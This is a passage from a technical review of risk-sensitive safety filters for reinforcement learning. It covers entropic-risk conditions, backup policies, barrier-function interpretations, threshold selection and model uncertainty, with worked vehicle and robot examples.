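Lederer and colleagues point out that S is therefore often smaller than the safe region. The designer also has to find S, since they do not know in advance which safe states are recoverable. Lederer and colleagues use the sub-level set of V as their candidate for S.

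### The condition and its guarantee

The condition on a policy is

R_β[V(x⁺)] ≤ ξ for every state x with V(x) ≤ ξ̄

where x⁺ is the next state under that policy and the inner threshold ξ is smaller than ξ̄. Proposition 1 of both papers states that such a policy is one-step δ-safe with

δ = exp(β(ξ − ξ̄))

The proof applies the Chernoff step with V(x⁺) as the cost and ξ̄ as the limit. If ξ̄ = 10, ξ = 5.4 and β = 1, then δ = exp(−4.6), or about 1%.

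The inner threshold, ξ, limits the risk of the next state's value, but the value itself may exceed ξ quite often. The state stays in the outer set, V ≤ ξ̄, with probability 1 − δ. Lederer and colleagues word the proposition as safety on the inner set, V ≤ ξ, but their proof only bounds the probability that V(x⁺) exceeds ξ̄. For the inner set, the same argument would give a bound of exp(0) = 1, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee for the outer set still covers a system that starts in the inner set, because the inner set is part of the outer one.

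Lederer and colleagues describe the gap ξ̄ − ξ as a safety margin. From a state at the outer limit, the policy has to lower the risk-adjusted value by the whole gap in a single step. In the example, this is a steep drop from 10 to 5.4. A gap of 0.46 with β = 10 gives the same δ and requires a much smaller drop, but the larger β also raises the entropic risk that has to stay under the threshold.

### Proving that a set cannot be kept

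A policy that fails this condition may still be safe, because the Chernoff bound overestimates the probability of failure. Proposition 2, which appears only in the journal version, can give a definite negative answer. It uses the risk measure with a negative parameter. With β kept positive, this is

R_{−β}[C] = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βC)]

Small costs now dominate the average, so the result lies between the best case and the mean. It is an optimistic counterpart of the entropic risk.

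The derivation mirrors the Chernoff step. The quantity exp(−β(V(x⁺) − ξ̄)) is at least 1 when the next state stays in the set and is positive otherwise, so its average is an upper bound on the probability of staying:

P(V(x⁺) ≤ ξ̄) ≤ exp(−β(R_{−β}[V(x⁺)] − ξ̄))

If even the optimistic risk exceeds ξ̄ by m at some state in the set, the probability of leaving the set from that state is at least 1 − exp(−βm). The policy therefore cannot be one-step δ-safe on the set for any δ below this bound. With β = 1 and m = 3, the system leaves at least 95% of the time from that state.

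One bad state in the set is enough for this negative result, whereas Proposition 1 requires every state in the set to pass. A bad state outside the set doesn't count, because what happens from there doesn't affect whether the system stays inside. The result also applies only to this set. The same policy might be δ-safe on a smaller set, or on one derived from a different safety cost.

Many policies fail both tests. Suppose the outer limit is 10, the target is δ = 1%, and the next state's value from the worst state in the set is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.

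| Mean of the next state's value | True chance of leaving the set | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to about 6.97 | at most 0.12% | Proposition 1 proves that the policy meets the target |
| 6.97 to 7.67 | 0.12% to 1% | The policy meets the target, but neither test shows it |
| 7.67 to 10.14 | 1% to 56% | The policy misses the target, but neither test shows it |
| above 10.14 | more than 56% | Proposition 2 proves that the policy misses the target |

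These are the results with the best β for each test. The gap is wide because the entropic risk is never below the mean and its optimistic counterpart is never above it. Proposition 1 can therefore succeed only if the mean is below ξ̄ at every state in the set, and Proposition 2 only if the mean is above ξ̄ at at least one of them. The second test detects severe failures, but it can miss a policy that leaves the set half the time.

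Lederer and colleagues attribute the undecided cases mainly to these bounds. The choice of cost also contributes, because it determines how closely the sub-level set matches the states that are actually safe.

### Two policies and a filter

Both propositions judge a policy that already exists. To obtain a safe one, Lederer and colleagues use an algorithm with three stages.

1. **Train a task policy.** Draw a model of the dynamics from the model distribution F, run the policy on it in simulation, and update the policy to earn more reward. Repeat until the policy stops improving. This stage ignores safety.
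2. **Train a backup policy.** Follow the same procedure, but minimise the average of V over starting states. This stage ignores the task.
3. **Run the real system through a safety filter.** At each step, take the action u closest to the task policy's action for which R_β[V(f(x, u, ω))] ≤ ξ, where V is the safety value function of the backup policy.

Suppose the car's task policy proposes no braking. The road ahead is dry with probability 95% and icy with probability 5%. The thresholds are as before, with ξ̄ = 10, ξ = 5.4 and β = 1.

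| Braking | V of next state if dry | V of next state if icy | Mean | Entropic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8 | 14 | 8.30 | 11.05 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 | 5.30 | 8.05 |
| 40% | 4 | 7 | 4.15 | 4.67 |
| 60% | 3 | 5 | 3.10 | 3.28 |

Of these four actions, the filter selects 40% braking, the lightest that keeps the risk at or below 5.4. Capping the mean at 5.4 instead would have allowed 20% braking. That action takes the car out of the set whenever the road is icy, which is five times as often as the 1% target permits.

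The first two stages take place entirely in simulation, so the policies can learn without the real system failing. This advantage depends on F describing the real system well. The third stage needs little computation compared with filters that plan a whole sequence of actions at every step, because V already summarises what happens later and the controller only has to search over one action.

Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the backup policy. Lederer and colleagues favour actor-critic methods, which learn the policy and its value function V together. Training does not use the exponential, so the backup policy and V are risk-neutral, and risk aversion enters only at the third stage.

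The guarantee still holds, because the Chernoff step works for any function V whose sub-level set is safe. This is also why V can describe the backup policy even though the system mostly follows the task policy.

A recent alternative, *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026), does use an exponential in training. It trains an emergency controller to make the probability of remaining in a safe set decay as slowly as possible over time. The probability of surviving many steps is the average of a product of one-step survival probabilities. Writing each factor as the exponential of its logarithm turns this into the average exponential of a sum, which is the form of a risk-sensitive control problem. This expression equals the survival probability exactly, whereas the exponential in the filter gives an upper bound on the probability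 of failure. The method also evaluates each emergency action against the worst action the regular controller could take. Its theory covers finite sets of states and actions, while Lederer and colleagues allow continuous ones.

### Why the filter can always find an action

The filter needs at least one action that meets its condition, and the backup policy provides one. If this policy satisfies Proposition 1, its action meets the condition in every state with V ≤ ξ̄, so the filter can always fall back on that action. Whatever action the filter selects in such a state, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the next state also has V ≤ ξ̄, where the backup action is again available. Lederer and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the cost and the dynamics, suitable values of β and ξ exist for a trained backup policy.

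With probability up to δ, the state leaves the set and the argument no longer applies. The system may still be safe, since the set is only part of the safe region, but the filter may have no permissible action. Curi and colleagues therefore switch to the backup policy whenever V exceeds ξ and return to the filter once V has fallen again.

Their filter also differs in that it limits the expected value of V under the worst model in a set of plausible ones, so the controller has to search for the worst model and the best action at the same time. This search is computationally hard, so Lederer and colleagues replaced the worst case with the entropic average over F.

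Curi and colleagues' simulations show how much the backup policy can matter. In one, an aircraft had to raise its pitch angle from −0.2 radians without exceeding 0. Their method was the only one of four that never exceeded the limit, and its reward was comparable to the others'. In a second task, a running robot had to stay below a speed limit, and doing nothing was enough to slow it down. A competing method without a learned backup policy also avoided all violations in this task.

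The argument for feasibility assumes that one controller chooses the whole action. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, consider several robots that share their positions but choose their actions separately. Each robot first looks for an action that meets the condition even if all the others act in the worst possible way. If any robot finds one, the group meets the condition. A robot that finds none stays close to its backup action, and if all of them do so, the group also meets the condition. In simulations with two to four robots that had to avoid one another, violations fell as β rose, and the error in reaching the target grew noticeably only with four robots. Each result is an average over just ten runs.

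### What the backup policy costs in performance

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews related methods and identifies a common source of excessive caution. Such filters judge an action by whether the backup policy could recover afterwards. If the backup policy can only brake, the filter may force the car to brake even though the task policy was about to steer safely round the lorry. One of the reviewed methods, gatekeeper, reduces the problem by searching for the longest time that the system can follow the task policy and still switch safely to the backup policy.

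The entropic filter also evaluates safety through the backup policy, but this problem affects it less because it learns that policy instead of using a fixed manoeuvre. A perfectly trained backup policy has the lowest possible V in every state, so it would steer round the lorry if that were safer than braking. In practice, training is approximate, and a poor backup policy will cause unnecessary interventions.

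Training the task policy without the filter can also reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that such a policy may keep proposing unsafe actions, making the system jerk back and forth as the filter overrides them. The paper proves that this loss is avoidable if the agent trains with the filter in place and the filter intervenes only when an action would leave the largest set in which the system can stay safe forever. Under these conditions, the filtered policy performs as well as the best safe policy.

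That theorem does not cover the algorithm above. Lederer and colleagues train the task policy without the filter, and their filter blocks some harmless actions because the Chernoff bound is loose. The allowed action closest to the proposed one is also not necessarily the most rewarding. Training the task policy with the filter would be a natural change, although Oh and colleagues' proof of optimality would still require a less restrictive filter.

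### The barrier-function reading

Control engineers have a standard tool for keeping a system inside a set, and the entropic condition is a version of it. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give the definition for a system without noise. A function h, which is zero or positive on the set and negative outside it, is a control barrier function if there is a number α between 0 and 1 such that in every state some action achieves

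h(x⁺) ≥ αh(x)

With α = 0.9, a state with h = 10 must be followed by one with h of at least 9. The system can approach the edge of the set, where h = 0, but never cross it. With α = 0, it may reach the edge in one step.

Lederer and colleagues observe that B(x) = ξ − V(x) plays the role of h. Since constants can move in and out of the risk measure, R_β[V(x⁺)] ≤ ξ is the same as

−R_β[−B(x⁺)] ≥ 0

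The left-hand side is a pessimistic estimate of the next barrier value, so the condition is the barrier condition with α = 0 and this estimate in place of the exact value. The backup policy supplies the action that the definition requires. A suitable h, which is usually the hard part of the barrier method to find, is found here by reinforcement learning.

The later paper on groups of robots measures the barrier from the outer limit, with h = ξ̄ − V, and generalises the condition to

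−R_β[−h(x⁺)] ≥ αh(x) + ε

Setting α = 0 and ε = ξ̄ − ξ recovers the original filter. A positive α also slows the approach to the edge. If ξ̄ = 10, α = 0.5 and ε = 0, the cap on the risk of the next value is 6 at V = 2 and 9 at V = 8. At the edge, the cap is 10, which equals the outer limit, so the bound on the probability of leaving is 1. The simulations with groups of robots used α = 0.1 and ε = 0, so the theorem does not guarantee their low numbers of violations.

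Earlier barrier conditions used other risk measures. Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, developed them for coherent measures such as CVaR. *A Risk-Aware Control* (2023) uses the largest CVaR over a family of possible distributions. If the CVaR of −h(x⁺) at level δ is at most −αh(x), then h(x⁺) is at least αh(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. This needs no margin, because δ is already part of the measure. The entropic condition gives a probability guarantee only through the margin, and gives none when ξ = ξ̄.

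A learned V is an approximation, and Tan and colleagues provide evidence on how well it works as a barrier. They study systems without noise in which the agent earns 1 for every step until it fails, which is equivalent to a cost of 1 for every step after failure. Under the best policy, V is then 0 wherever the agent can stay safe forever, and γ^k/(1 − γ) wherever failure is unavoidable and k steps away. With γ = 0.99 and failure at most ten steps away, V is at least 90 in the irrecoverable states, so in theory a threshold can easily separate the two groups.

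Tan and colleagues then trained neural networks to balance a pole on a cart, a standard task. A plain network scored 493 out of 500, but its value function met the barrier conditions in only 48% of sampled states. Restricting the network's output to the range that V can take raised this to 75%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that V is a valid barrier, perhaps because a successful policy rarely visits the dangerous states where V has to be accurate. Lederer and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the errors in V are small, but a designer would have to check the learned function separately to know whether they are.

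### A vehicle and an obstacle

Lederer and colleagues illustrate the filter with a simulated vehicle that moves at most 0.1 per step on a plane. It must reach a target 2.5 to the left of the origin without entering a circular obstacle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The safety cost is zero at distances of 2 or more from the origin and rises linearly to 1 at the obstacle's edge, so ĉ = 1. The problem is simple enough to solve by hand, without learning.

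The task policy drives the vehicle straight at the target and hits the obstacle from many starting points. The backup policy drives it directly away from the centre at full speed, which avoids the obstacle but never reaches the target. When the dynamics are known exactly, the filter combines the two policies, and the vehicle skirts the edge of the obstacle on its way to the target. V depends only on the distance from the centre, so its sub-level sets are bounded by circles. The filter therefore behaves much like one with the usual hand-designed barrier function, the distance from the centre minus the radius.

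They then added an uncertain term to the filter's model. It shifts the vehicle up or down by as much as 0.55 per step but never sideways. They compared two ways of allowing for it.

- **Uniform tightening.** This approach lowers the threshold on V and otherwise ignores the uncertainty, which amounts to drawing a larger circle around the obstacle. The vehicle kept its distance on all sides, including those where the uncertainty posed no danger.
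- **Risk aversion.** With β = 10, the filter kept the vehicle well away above and below the obstacle but let it come close on the left and right, almost as it had with exact knowledge.

If the vehicle is 1.2 above the obstacle's centre, a downward shift of 0.5 leaves it 0.7 from the centre, well inside the obstacle. If it is 1.2 to the left, the same shift moves it slightly farther away, to 1.3. The entropic risk of V(x⁺) is therefore high in the first position and low in the second, and the filter makes the vehicle give way only where the uncertainty could cause a collision. A designer could build a barrier with the same shape by hand for this problem, but would first have to work out which directions are dangerous.

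The simulated vehicle followed the exact dynamics throughout, and the uncertain term existed only in the filter's model. The comparison therefore shows where each filter makes the vehicle keep its distance, but not how many collisions either filter would prevent if the vertical shifts actually occurred.

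## Which thresholds are admissible

The designer has to set the vehicle filter's three numbers in order. The cost threshold ĉ comes first, along with the safety cost c(x). The outer limit ξ̄ depends on the backup policy's V, so it comes after training. The inner threshold ξ comes last, together with β. A poor choice of ĉ can leave no workable ξ.

### From the cost threshold to the outer limit

In an unsafe state x, the immediate cost is at least ĉ. The Bellman equation adds the discounted average value of the next state, which cannot be below the lowest value that V takes anywhere. Therefore

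V(x) = c(x) + γ E[V(x⁺)] ≥ ĉ + γ min V

Every state where V is below ĉ + γ min V must be safe, so Curi and colleagues set ξ̄ to that value. This argument assumes the Bellman equation, which can fail when V averages over several fixed models. Their sub-level set excludes states where V equals ξ̄. Lederer and colleagues include those states, so under their definition ξ̄ should be slightly lower. If the minimum of V is unknown, the designer can replace it with zero, which gives ξ̄ = ĉ.

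The formula is cautious because it assumes that the cheapest unsafe state could lead straight to the best state anywhere. Lederer and colleagues therefore also suggest using the lowest V found on the unsafe states themselves:

ξ̄ = the largest number for which V(x) ≥ ξ̄ in every unsafe state x

In the vehicle example, ĉ = 1 and V is zero far from the obstacle, so the formula gives ξ̄ = 1. But a vehicle retreating from the obstacle's edge at 0.1 per step incurs costs of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on, which add up to about 5.5 if there is little discounting. A limit of 1 excludes everything within 1.6 of the obstacle's centre, while a limit of 5.5 excludes only the obstacle, whose radius is 1. (Lederer and colleagues report a limit of 48.87, which is impossible at this speed. It matches a speed of 0.01 and γ = 0.999, so the printed speed is probably wrong.)

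The direct method requires a search over all unsafe states. If a numerical search misses the lowest point, ξ̄ will be too high and the filter will treat some unsafe states as safe. Setting ξ̄ = ĉ avoids this risk.

### The shape of the safety cost

With an indicator cost, which is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the formula gives ξ̄ = 1. Curi and colleagues point out that the sub-level set can then match the safe region exactly if there is no noise. The two match for the vehicle because it can always retreat, which makes V equal to 0 everywhere outside the obstacle.

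A ramp-shaped cost can exclude safe states even with the best ξ̄. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a car crawls down a long lane between parked lorries at a cost of 0.3 per step, so its V is close to 3. If a brief scrape costs 1 and the car incurs no further cost, V at the scrape is only 1. To exclude the scrape, the outer limit cannot exceed 1, so the filter also rules out the harmless crawl.

Matching the safe region exactly is not always desirable, however, because that region can include irrecoverable states. Suppose a zero-cost state leads with certainty to an unsafe state whose V is ξ̄. The zero-cost state then has value γξ̄, which is below ξ̄, so it belongs to the sub-level set even though the system is about to fail. No ξ below ξ̄ can work there. Excluding this state requires giving it an immediate cost of more than (1 − γ)ξ̄, or 10% of ξ̄ when γ = 0.9. An indicator cost cannot do this because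 it is zero in every safe state. A ramp can, but for a car it would have to depend on speed as well as distance.

Lowering ξ̄ can also help, so the less conservative limit is not always better. If a crash is permanent and costs 1 at every step from then on, V is 10 after the crash and 10 × 0.9^k at k steps before it. The direct method sets ξ̄ to 10, which excludes none of the states where a crash is unavoidable. The formula sets it to 1, which excludes those up to 21 steps before the crash.

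Because the indicator is hard to learn from, Lederer and colleagues' work on groups of robots uses continuous extensions of it that avoid the jump at the boundary. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a two-valued signal when it trains its filter. The reward is 1 for each step inside a safe set and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving it, which ends the episode. Values therefore lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ).

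### Conditions for a workable inner threshold

Even with a valid outer limit, the backup policy may be unable to keep the system in the set. Theorem 1 of Lederer and colleagues gives three conditions, involving nonnegative constants θ₁ to θ₄, under which suitable values of β and ξ exist.

- Some policy has V(x) ≤ θ₁c(x) + θ₂ in every state, with θ₁ < 1/(1 − γ).
- Every policy has V(x) ≥ θ₃c(x) + θ₄ in every state.
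- The cost threshold satisfies ĉ > θ₂ / (θ₃(1 − θ₁(1 − γ))) − θ₄/θ₃.

The backup policy is then one-step δ-safe for some δ below 1. The theorem uses the β and ξ that minimize δ subject to the condition of Proposition 1.

The first condition requires a policy that lowers the cost over time. If the cost stayed at c(x) forever, V(x) would be c(x)/(1 − γ), so some policy must do better than this, apart from the offset θ₂. If a policy multiplies the cost by ρ < 1 at every step, then V(x) = c(x)/(1 − γρ). With γ = 0.9, cutting the cost by 11% per step gives θ₁ ≈ 5.

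*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar bound for systems in which an energy-like function shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step. In a simple numerical example, the computed value function lay within the predicted bounds. The condition is harder to meet when costs rise before they fall. If they can first rise by a factor of M, this argument gives θ₁ = M/(1 − γρ), and meeting the condition in the 11% example requires M to be below 2.

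The second condition is easy to satisfy. V is never below the immediate cost, so θ₃ = 1 and θ₄ = 0 always work.

The third condition sets the lower bound on ĉ. With γ = 0.9, θ₂ = θ₃ = 1 and θ₄ = 0, it becomes ĉ > 1/(1 − 0.1θ₁).

| θ₁ | Cut in cost per step that gives this θ₁ | ĉ must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 44% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 11% | 2 |
| 8 | 2.8% | 5 |
| 9 | 1.2% | 10 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 100 |

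A system that recovers slowly therefore needs a much higher ĉ. The cost of unsafe states has to rise relative to the offset. Multiplying the whole cost function by ten does not help, because θ₂ grows tenfold too.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that when a designer adds a penalty for failure to the task's reward, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy avoid failure whenever possible. A large enough penalty outweighs the reward in that setting, but here ĉ has to outweigh θ₂, which may include the cost of failures that noise makes unavoidable. Raising ĉ can therefore raise θ₂ as well.

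### Noise and the offset

If θ₂ and θ₄ are both zero, any positive ĉ is enough. Noise is a common reason for a positive θ₂, because it keeps causing costs however good the policy is. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect with a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which can grow without bound as γ approaches 1. Raising γ relaxes the limit on θ₁ but can therefore make θ₂ much larger.

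The second condition can offset most of this increase. Suppose θ₁ = 5, θ₂ = 0.1/(1 − γ), and the expected cost is at least 0.1 at every later step under any policy. With θ₄ = 0, which is always valid, ĉ must exceed 10.5 at γ = 0.99 and 100.5 at γ = 0.999. But the unavoidable costs also raise the lower bound on V, which allows θ₄ = 0.1γ/(1 − γ) and reduces the required ĉ to about 0.6 in both cases.

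### How the proof works

The first step is to solve the Bellman equation for the expected next value:

E[V(x⁺)] = (V(x) − c(x)) / γ

The backup policy minimises V, so its value in any state is at most that of the policy in the first condition. Hence V(x) ≤ θ₁c(x) + θ₂, which means that c(x) is at least (V(x) − θ₂)/θ₁. Substituting this gives

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ (1/γ)(1 − 1/θ₁)V(x) + θ₂/(γθ₁)

For γ = 0.9, θ₁ = 5 and θ₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.889V(x) + 0.222. Within the set V(x) ≤ ξ̄, it is largest when V(x) = ξ̄. If ξ̄ = 4, the next expected value is at most 3.78, so the system moves back into the set on average. If ξ̄ = 2, the bound is also 2 and no decrease is guaranteed, which is why ĉ has to exceed 2 in the example.

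In general, the bound is below ξ̄ when ξ̄ > θ₂/(1 − θ₁(1 − γ)). By the second condition, every unsafe state has a V of at least θ₃ĉ + θ₄, so the designer can use this number as ξ̄. Solving for ĉ gives the third condition. (The right-hand side is largest at ξ̄ only if θ₁ is at least 1, which the theorem does not state. A designer with a smaller θ₁ can replace it with 1, since costs are never negative, but this raises the required ĉ.)

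*Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) uses the same contraction for systems without noise. If its bound has no offset and holds in every state, V shrinks by a constant factor at each step and the system converges to its target. The paper also notes that if V is at most a fixed multiple of the cost even without discounting, the limit on θ₁ holds for every γ close enough to 1. With the offset in the example above, the bound on the expected value approaches 2 instead of 0.

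The last step replaces the expectation with entropic risk. R_β[V(x⁺)] approaches the mean as β falls to 0, so if the mean is at most 3.78, a small enough β keeps the risk below 4. If the risk is at most 3.9, for example, the designer can set ξ = 3.9. Proposition 1 then gives δ = exp(−0.1β), which is below 1.

### How much safety the theorem secures

A δ below 1 can still be far too high. For example, suppose a system enters an unsafe state with probability 50% at every step, whatever the controller does. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, then V is 4.5 in safe states and 5.5 in unsafe ones. The first two conditions therefore hold with θ₁ = θ₃ = 1 and θ₂ = θ₄ = 4.5. The third also holds, because it requires ĉ to exceed 0.5 and ĉ is 1, so the theorem applies even though the system is unsafe half the time.

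The guarantee in the worked example may be even weaker. Suppose the immediate cost never exceeds 4, so that V is at most 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. If the next value is known only to lie between 0 and 21 and to have a mean of at most 3.78, the best entropic bound on the probability of reaching 4 is 99.96%. A simpler bound from Curi and colleagues, which uses only the mean and the minimum of V, gives 3.78/4, or 94%. Raising ĉ cannot bring that bound below 89%, because the next expected value may still be 0.889 times ξ̄ or more.

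Entropic risk is more useful when the next value varies little. If that value is roughly normal with a mean of 3.78, the best bound is about 0.005% for a standard deviation of 0.05 and 98% for a standard deviation of 1. The theorem's conditions do not limit this spread, so they do not determine which case applies.

### When no small β works

The last step of the proof also needs an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. Lederer and colleagues expand the exponential as a series and argue that the terms after the mean vanish as β approaches 0. This argument works only if E[exp(βV(x⁺))] is finite for some positive β, and it can be infinite for all of them if V(x⁺) has a heavy tail. Even normally distributed gusts make it infinite for every positive β if the safety cost grows with the cube of the distance they push the vehicle.

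A single β must also work for every state in the set. If the noise becomes more extreme towards the edge of the set, there may be a suitable β for each state but no positive β that suits them all. A uniform bound on the exponential moments over the set prevents this.

Both problems disappear if the cost is bounded, because V then cannot exceed the highest cost divided by 1 − γ. Curi and colleagues assume such a bound. The later theorem does not, although Lederer and colleagues assume that V is bounded in a separate theorem for disturbances of limited size. A designer can cap the cost above ĉ, but the cost is then constant deep inside the unsafe region.

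### Errors in learning

Lederer and colleagues regard their conditions as mild. A simple hand-designed policy is enough to establish the first condition, which doesn't have to be verified for the trained policy. However, the proof assumes that the backup policy is the best possible in every state, and training only approximates such a policy.

They reply that an imperfect policy adds an error term to the contraction, so the theorem still holds with a higher ĉ. The increase is small if the policy is nearly optimal everywhere. For example, if its V is at most 0.1 above the minimum in every state, θ₂ rises from 1 to 1.1. The required ĉ then rises from 2 to 2.2 when θ₁ = 5, and from 10 to 11 when θ₁ = 9.

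Errors in the estimate of V matter more. Theorem 1 relies on the Bellman equation, which a learned V satisfies only approximately. Lederer and colleagues say that a sufficiently small error leaves the link between V and the safe region intact and does not directly affect their later results, but this is true of Proposition 1 and not of Theorem 1. Suppose the estimate can be off by up to 0.1 in any state. The error affects the boundary of the set, the present value and the next value. Allowing for all three raises the required ĉ from 2 to 3.8 when θ₁ = 5, and from 10 to 26.2 when θ₁ = 9, so the method is much more sensitive to errors in V when recovery is slow.

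## Taking the risk over uncertain models

Errors in V come on top of any errors in the model distribution F. Both V and the entropic risk of the next state are averages over F, so the designer has to construct F before any of the guarantees apply.

### Where the model distribution comes from

In the simplest case, the designer knows the equations but not all the numbers in them. Suppose a car's braking deceleration is uncertain, and the designer starts with a normal distribution with mean 8 m/s² and standard deviation 1. Four test stops, each with a measurement error of standard deviation 1, give an average reading of 7. Bayes' rule combines the starting distribution and the readings into a normal distribution with mean 7.2 and standard deviation 0.45. Each value drawn from this new distribution describes one possible car, so this distribution is F.

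Gaussian process regression does the same for a whole unknown function. The designer chooses a kernel, which sets how similar the outputs should be for nearby inputs. The predictions are precise near the data and uncertain far from it.

This method scales poorly to large datasets, so work on complex systems mostly uses ensembles of neural networks. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data and predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variance represents noise, while disagreement between the networks' means represents uncertainty from limited data. If five networks predict mean speeds of 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12 m/s, each with a noise variance of 0.5, their disagreement adds 0.8 to give a total variance of 1.3. More data should reduce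 the 0.8 from disagreement but not the 0.5 from noise.

Lederer and colleagues therefore still assume a lot about the "unknown" dynamics. For systems with random noise, they require both F and the noise distribution to be known, and the noise to have a mean of zero. Their largest simulation, of a running robot called Half-Cheetah, had only one unknown number, the mass of the robot's body. They gave the mass a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, drew 10 masses to train the policies and used 100 simulated robots to estimate the entropic risk. The simulated robot otherwise matched F, so the experiment did not test what happens when F is wrong.

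F also needs data collected before the filter exists. Curi and colleagues collected their first ten episodes with a random policy, which happened to be safe from the starting states they used. On a real car, collecting data with a random policy could be the most dangerous part of the procedure.

### Joint risk and model-only risk

For an action u in state x, the joint risk over noise and models that Lederer and colleagues limit is

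R_β[V(x⁺)] = (1/β) log E_f E_ω[exp(βV(f(x, u, ω)))]

where E_f averages over models drawn from F and E_ω averages over the noise. The alternative is to average over the noise first and apply the exponential only to the differences between models:

(1/β) log E_f[exp(β E_ω[V(f(x, u, ω))])]

The entropic risk of a cost is never below its mean, so the model-only risk never exceeds the joint risk. The gap can be large, as the table shows. In every row, a crash costs 100 and has an overall probability of 1%, and β = 0.05. For comparison, the last column shows the result of applying the entropic risk to the noise within each model and then taking a plain average over models.

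| Reason for the crashes | Joint risk | Risk over models only | Risk over noise only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gusts cause a crash on 1% of trips with any car | 18.1 | 1.0 | 18.1 |
| 1% of cars have bad brakes and always crash | 18.1 | 18.1 | 1.0 |
| 10% of cars have weak brakes and crash on 10% of trips | 18.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The model-only risk ignores the gusts. It also nearly ignores the weak brakes in the last row, because even the worse car has an expected cost of only 10.

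Model-only risk makes sense if the same system will run many times and only its average performance matters, because noise tends to cancel out across runs while an error in the model persists. It is harder to defend as a safety constraint, since a crash caused by a gust of wind does as much damage as one caused by bad brakes.

The joint risk of a single step depends only on the average of the models' predictions. Further testing would help in the second row but not in the first, and a designer cannot learn this from the joint risk without separately computing the model-only risk.

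Lederer and colleagues also have a version for disturbances with an unknown distribution but a known maximum size ω̄. It takes the risk over models with the disturbance set to zero and then lowers the cap to allow for the worst disturbance:

R_β[V(f(x, u, 0))] ≤ ξ − L_V L_f ω̄

Here L_f is the most that the next state can shift per unit of disturbance, and L_V is the most that V can change per unit of shift in the state. If ξ = 5.4, L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and ω̄ = 0.5, the cap is 4.4. This approach treats uncertainty about the model probabilistically and assumes worst-case disturbances, so it avoids the main weakness of model-only risk.

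### A constraint on the models alone

Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, developed the model-only approach for whole trajectories. "Soft-robust" means that the method weighs models by their probability instead of preparing for the worst one. They state the problem for returns. To convert it, let c_M be the expected total discounted cost of a policy under model M, where cost is the negative of return. The problem is then to

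minimise E_M[c_M] subject to (1/β) log E_M[exp(βc_M)] ≤ d

The objective and the constraint use the same cost, so this formulation limits the risk of poor performance. Using a separate safety cost in the constraint would make the constraint a safety limit.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to add a penalty with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

E_M[c_M] + λ(E_M[exp(βc_M)] − exp(βd))

The algorithm adjusts the policy to lower this expression and raises λ while the policy violates the constraint. In the policy update, each model's gradient has weight 1 + λβ exp(βc_M), so models under which the policy has a higher cost count for more. At β = 0.9, raising the cost by 5 multiplies the exponential term by 90.

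The published formulas have a sign error. They add the penalty to a return that the policy maximises, which rewards violations when λ is positive. The printed algorithm allows λ to become negative, in which case the updates correctly lower the risk when it is above the limit but also raise it when it is below.

At each iteration, the algorithm draws several models from the Bayesian posterior, simulates the policy under each and averages the gradients. It needs several trajectories per model to estimate c_M. With only one trajectory per model, the exponential would apply to a single noisy outcome, and the average would estimate the joint risk instead.

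Russel and colleagues found that these gradients varied too much, so they added an actor-critic version. It replaces the expected return under a model with the error in a one-step prediction of value. This error also depends on noise, so this version no longer solves exactly the problem above. They left the theoretical analysis to future work.

They ran three experiments with β = 0.9 and a required return of 1, which means d = −1.

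- **Choosing between three assets.** The first has a normally distributed return with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 4 and standard deviation 6. The third follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a mean of 3. A risk-neutral method chose the second asset, and the constrained method chose the third.
- **Managing an inventory.** Daily demand is random and the model is estimated from limited data. The constrained method had a slightly higher mean return and a smaller variance than a method that was averse only to noise.
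- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** The dynamics have no noise, so all the uncertainty is about the model. The constrained method cut the variance of the return by more than half compared with a risk-neutral method, with a similar mean. The method that was averse only to noise had about as much variance as the risk-neutral one.

We can learn little from the asset problem about ignorance of the true model, because its random returns stand in for the uncertain models. But it shows that the entropic risk is sensitive only to the bad tail. If we define cost as the negative of the return, the first two assets have entropic risks of 0.45 and 12.2. The third asset's entropic risk is at most −1 because its return never falls below 1, even though its large gains give the return an infinite variance.

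The pole task is the best evidence for the approach, since it has no noise and a method that considers only noise would have no risk to account for. However, the paper shows most results as plots of return distributions and does not report whether the final policies met the constraint.

### Adding noise to the soft-robust criterion

Russel and Petrik's later paper with Hau and colleagues, *RASR* (2022), applies the same risk measure to both noise and model uncertainty. It minimises the risk of the total cost and has no separate constraint.

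Its main result is that a policy's joint entropic risk equals its entropic risk under the average model, in which every transition has its mean posterior probability. The planner can therefore average the models once and solve a single risk-averse problem. An optimal policy can also be deterministic and depend only on the current state and the time.

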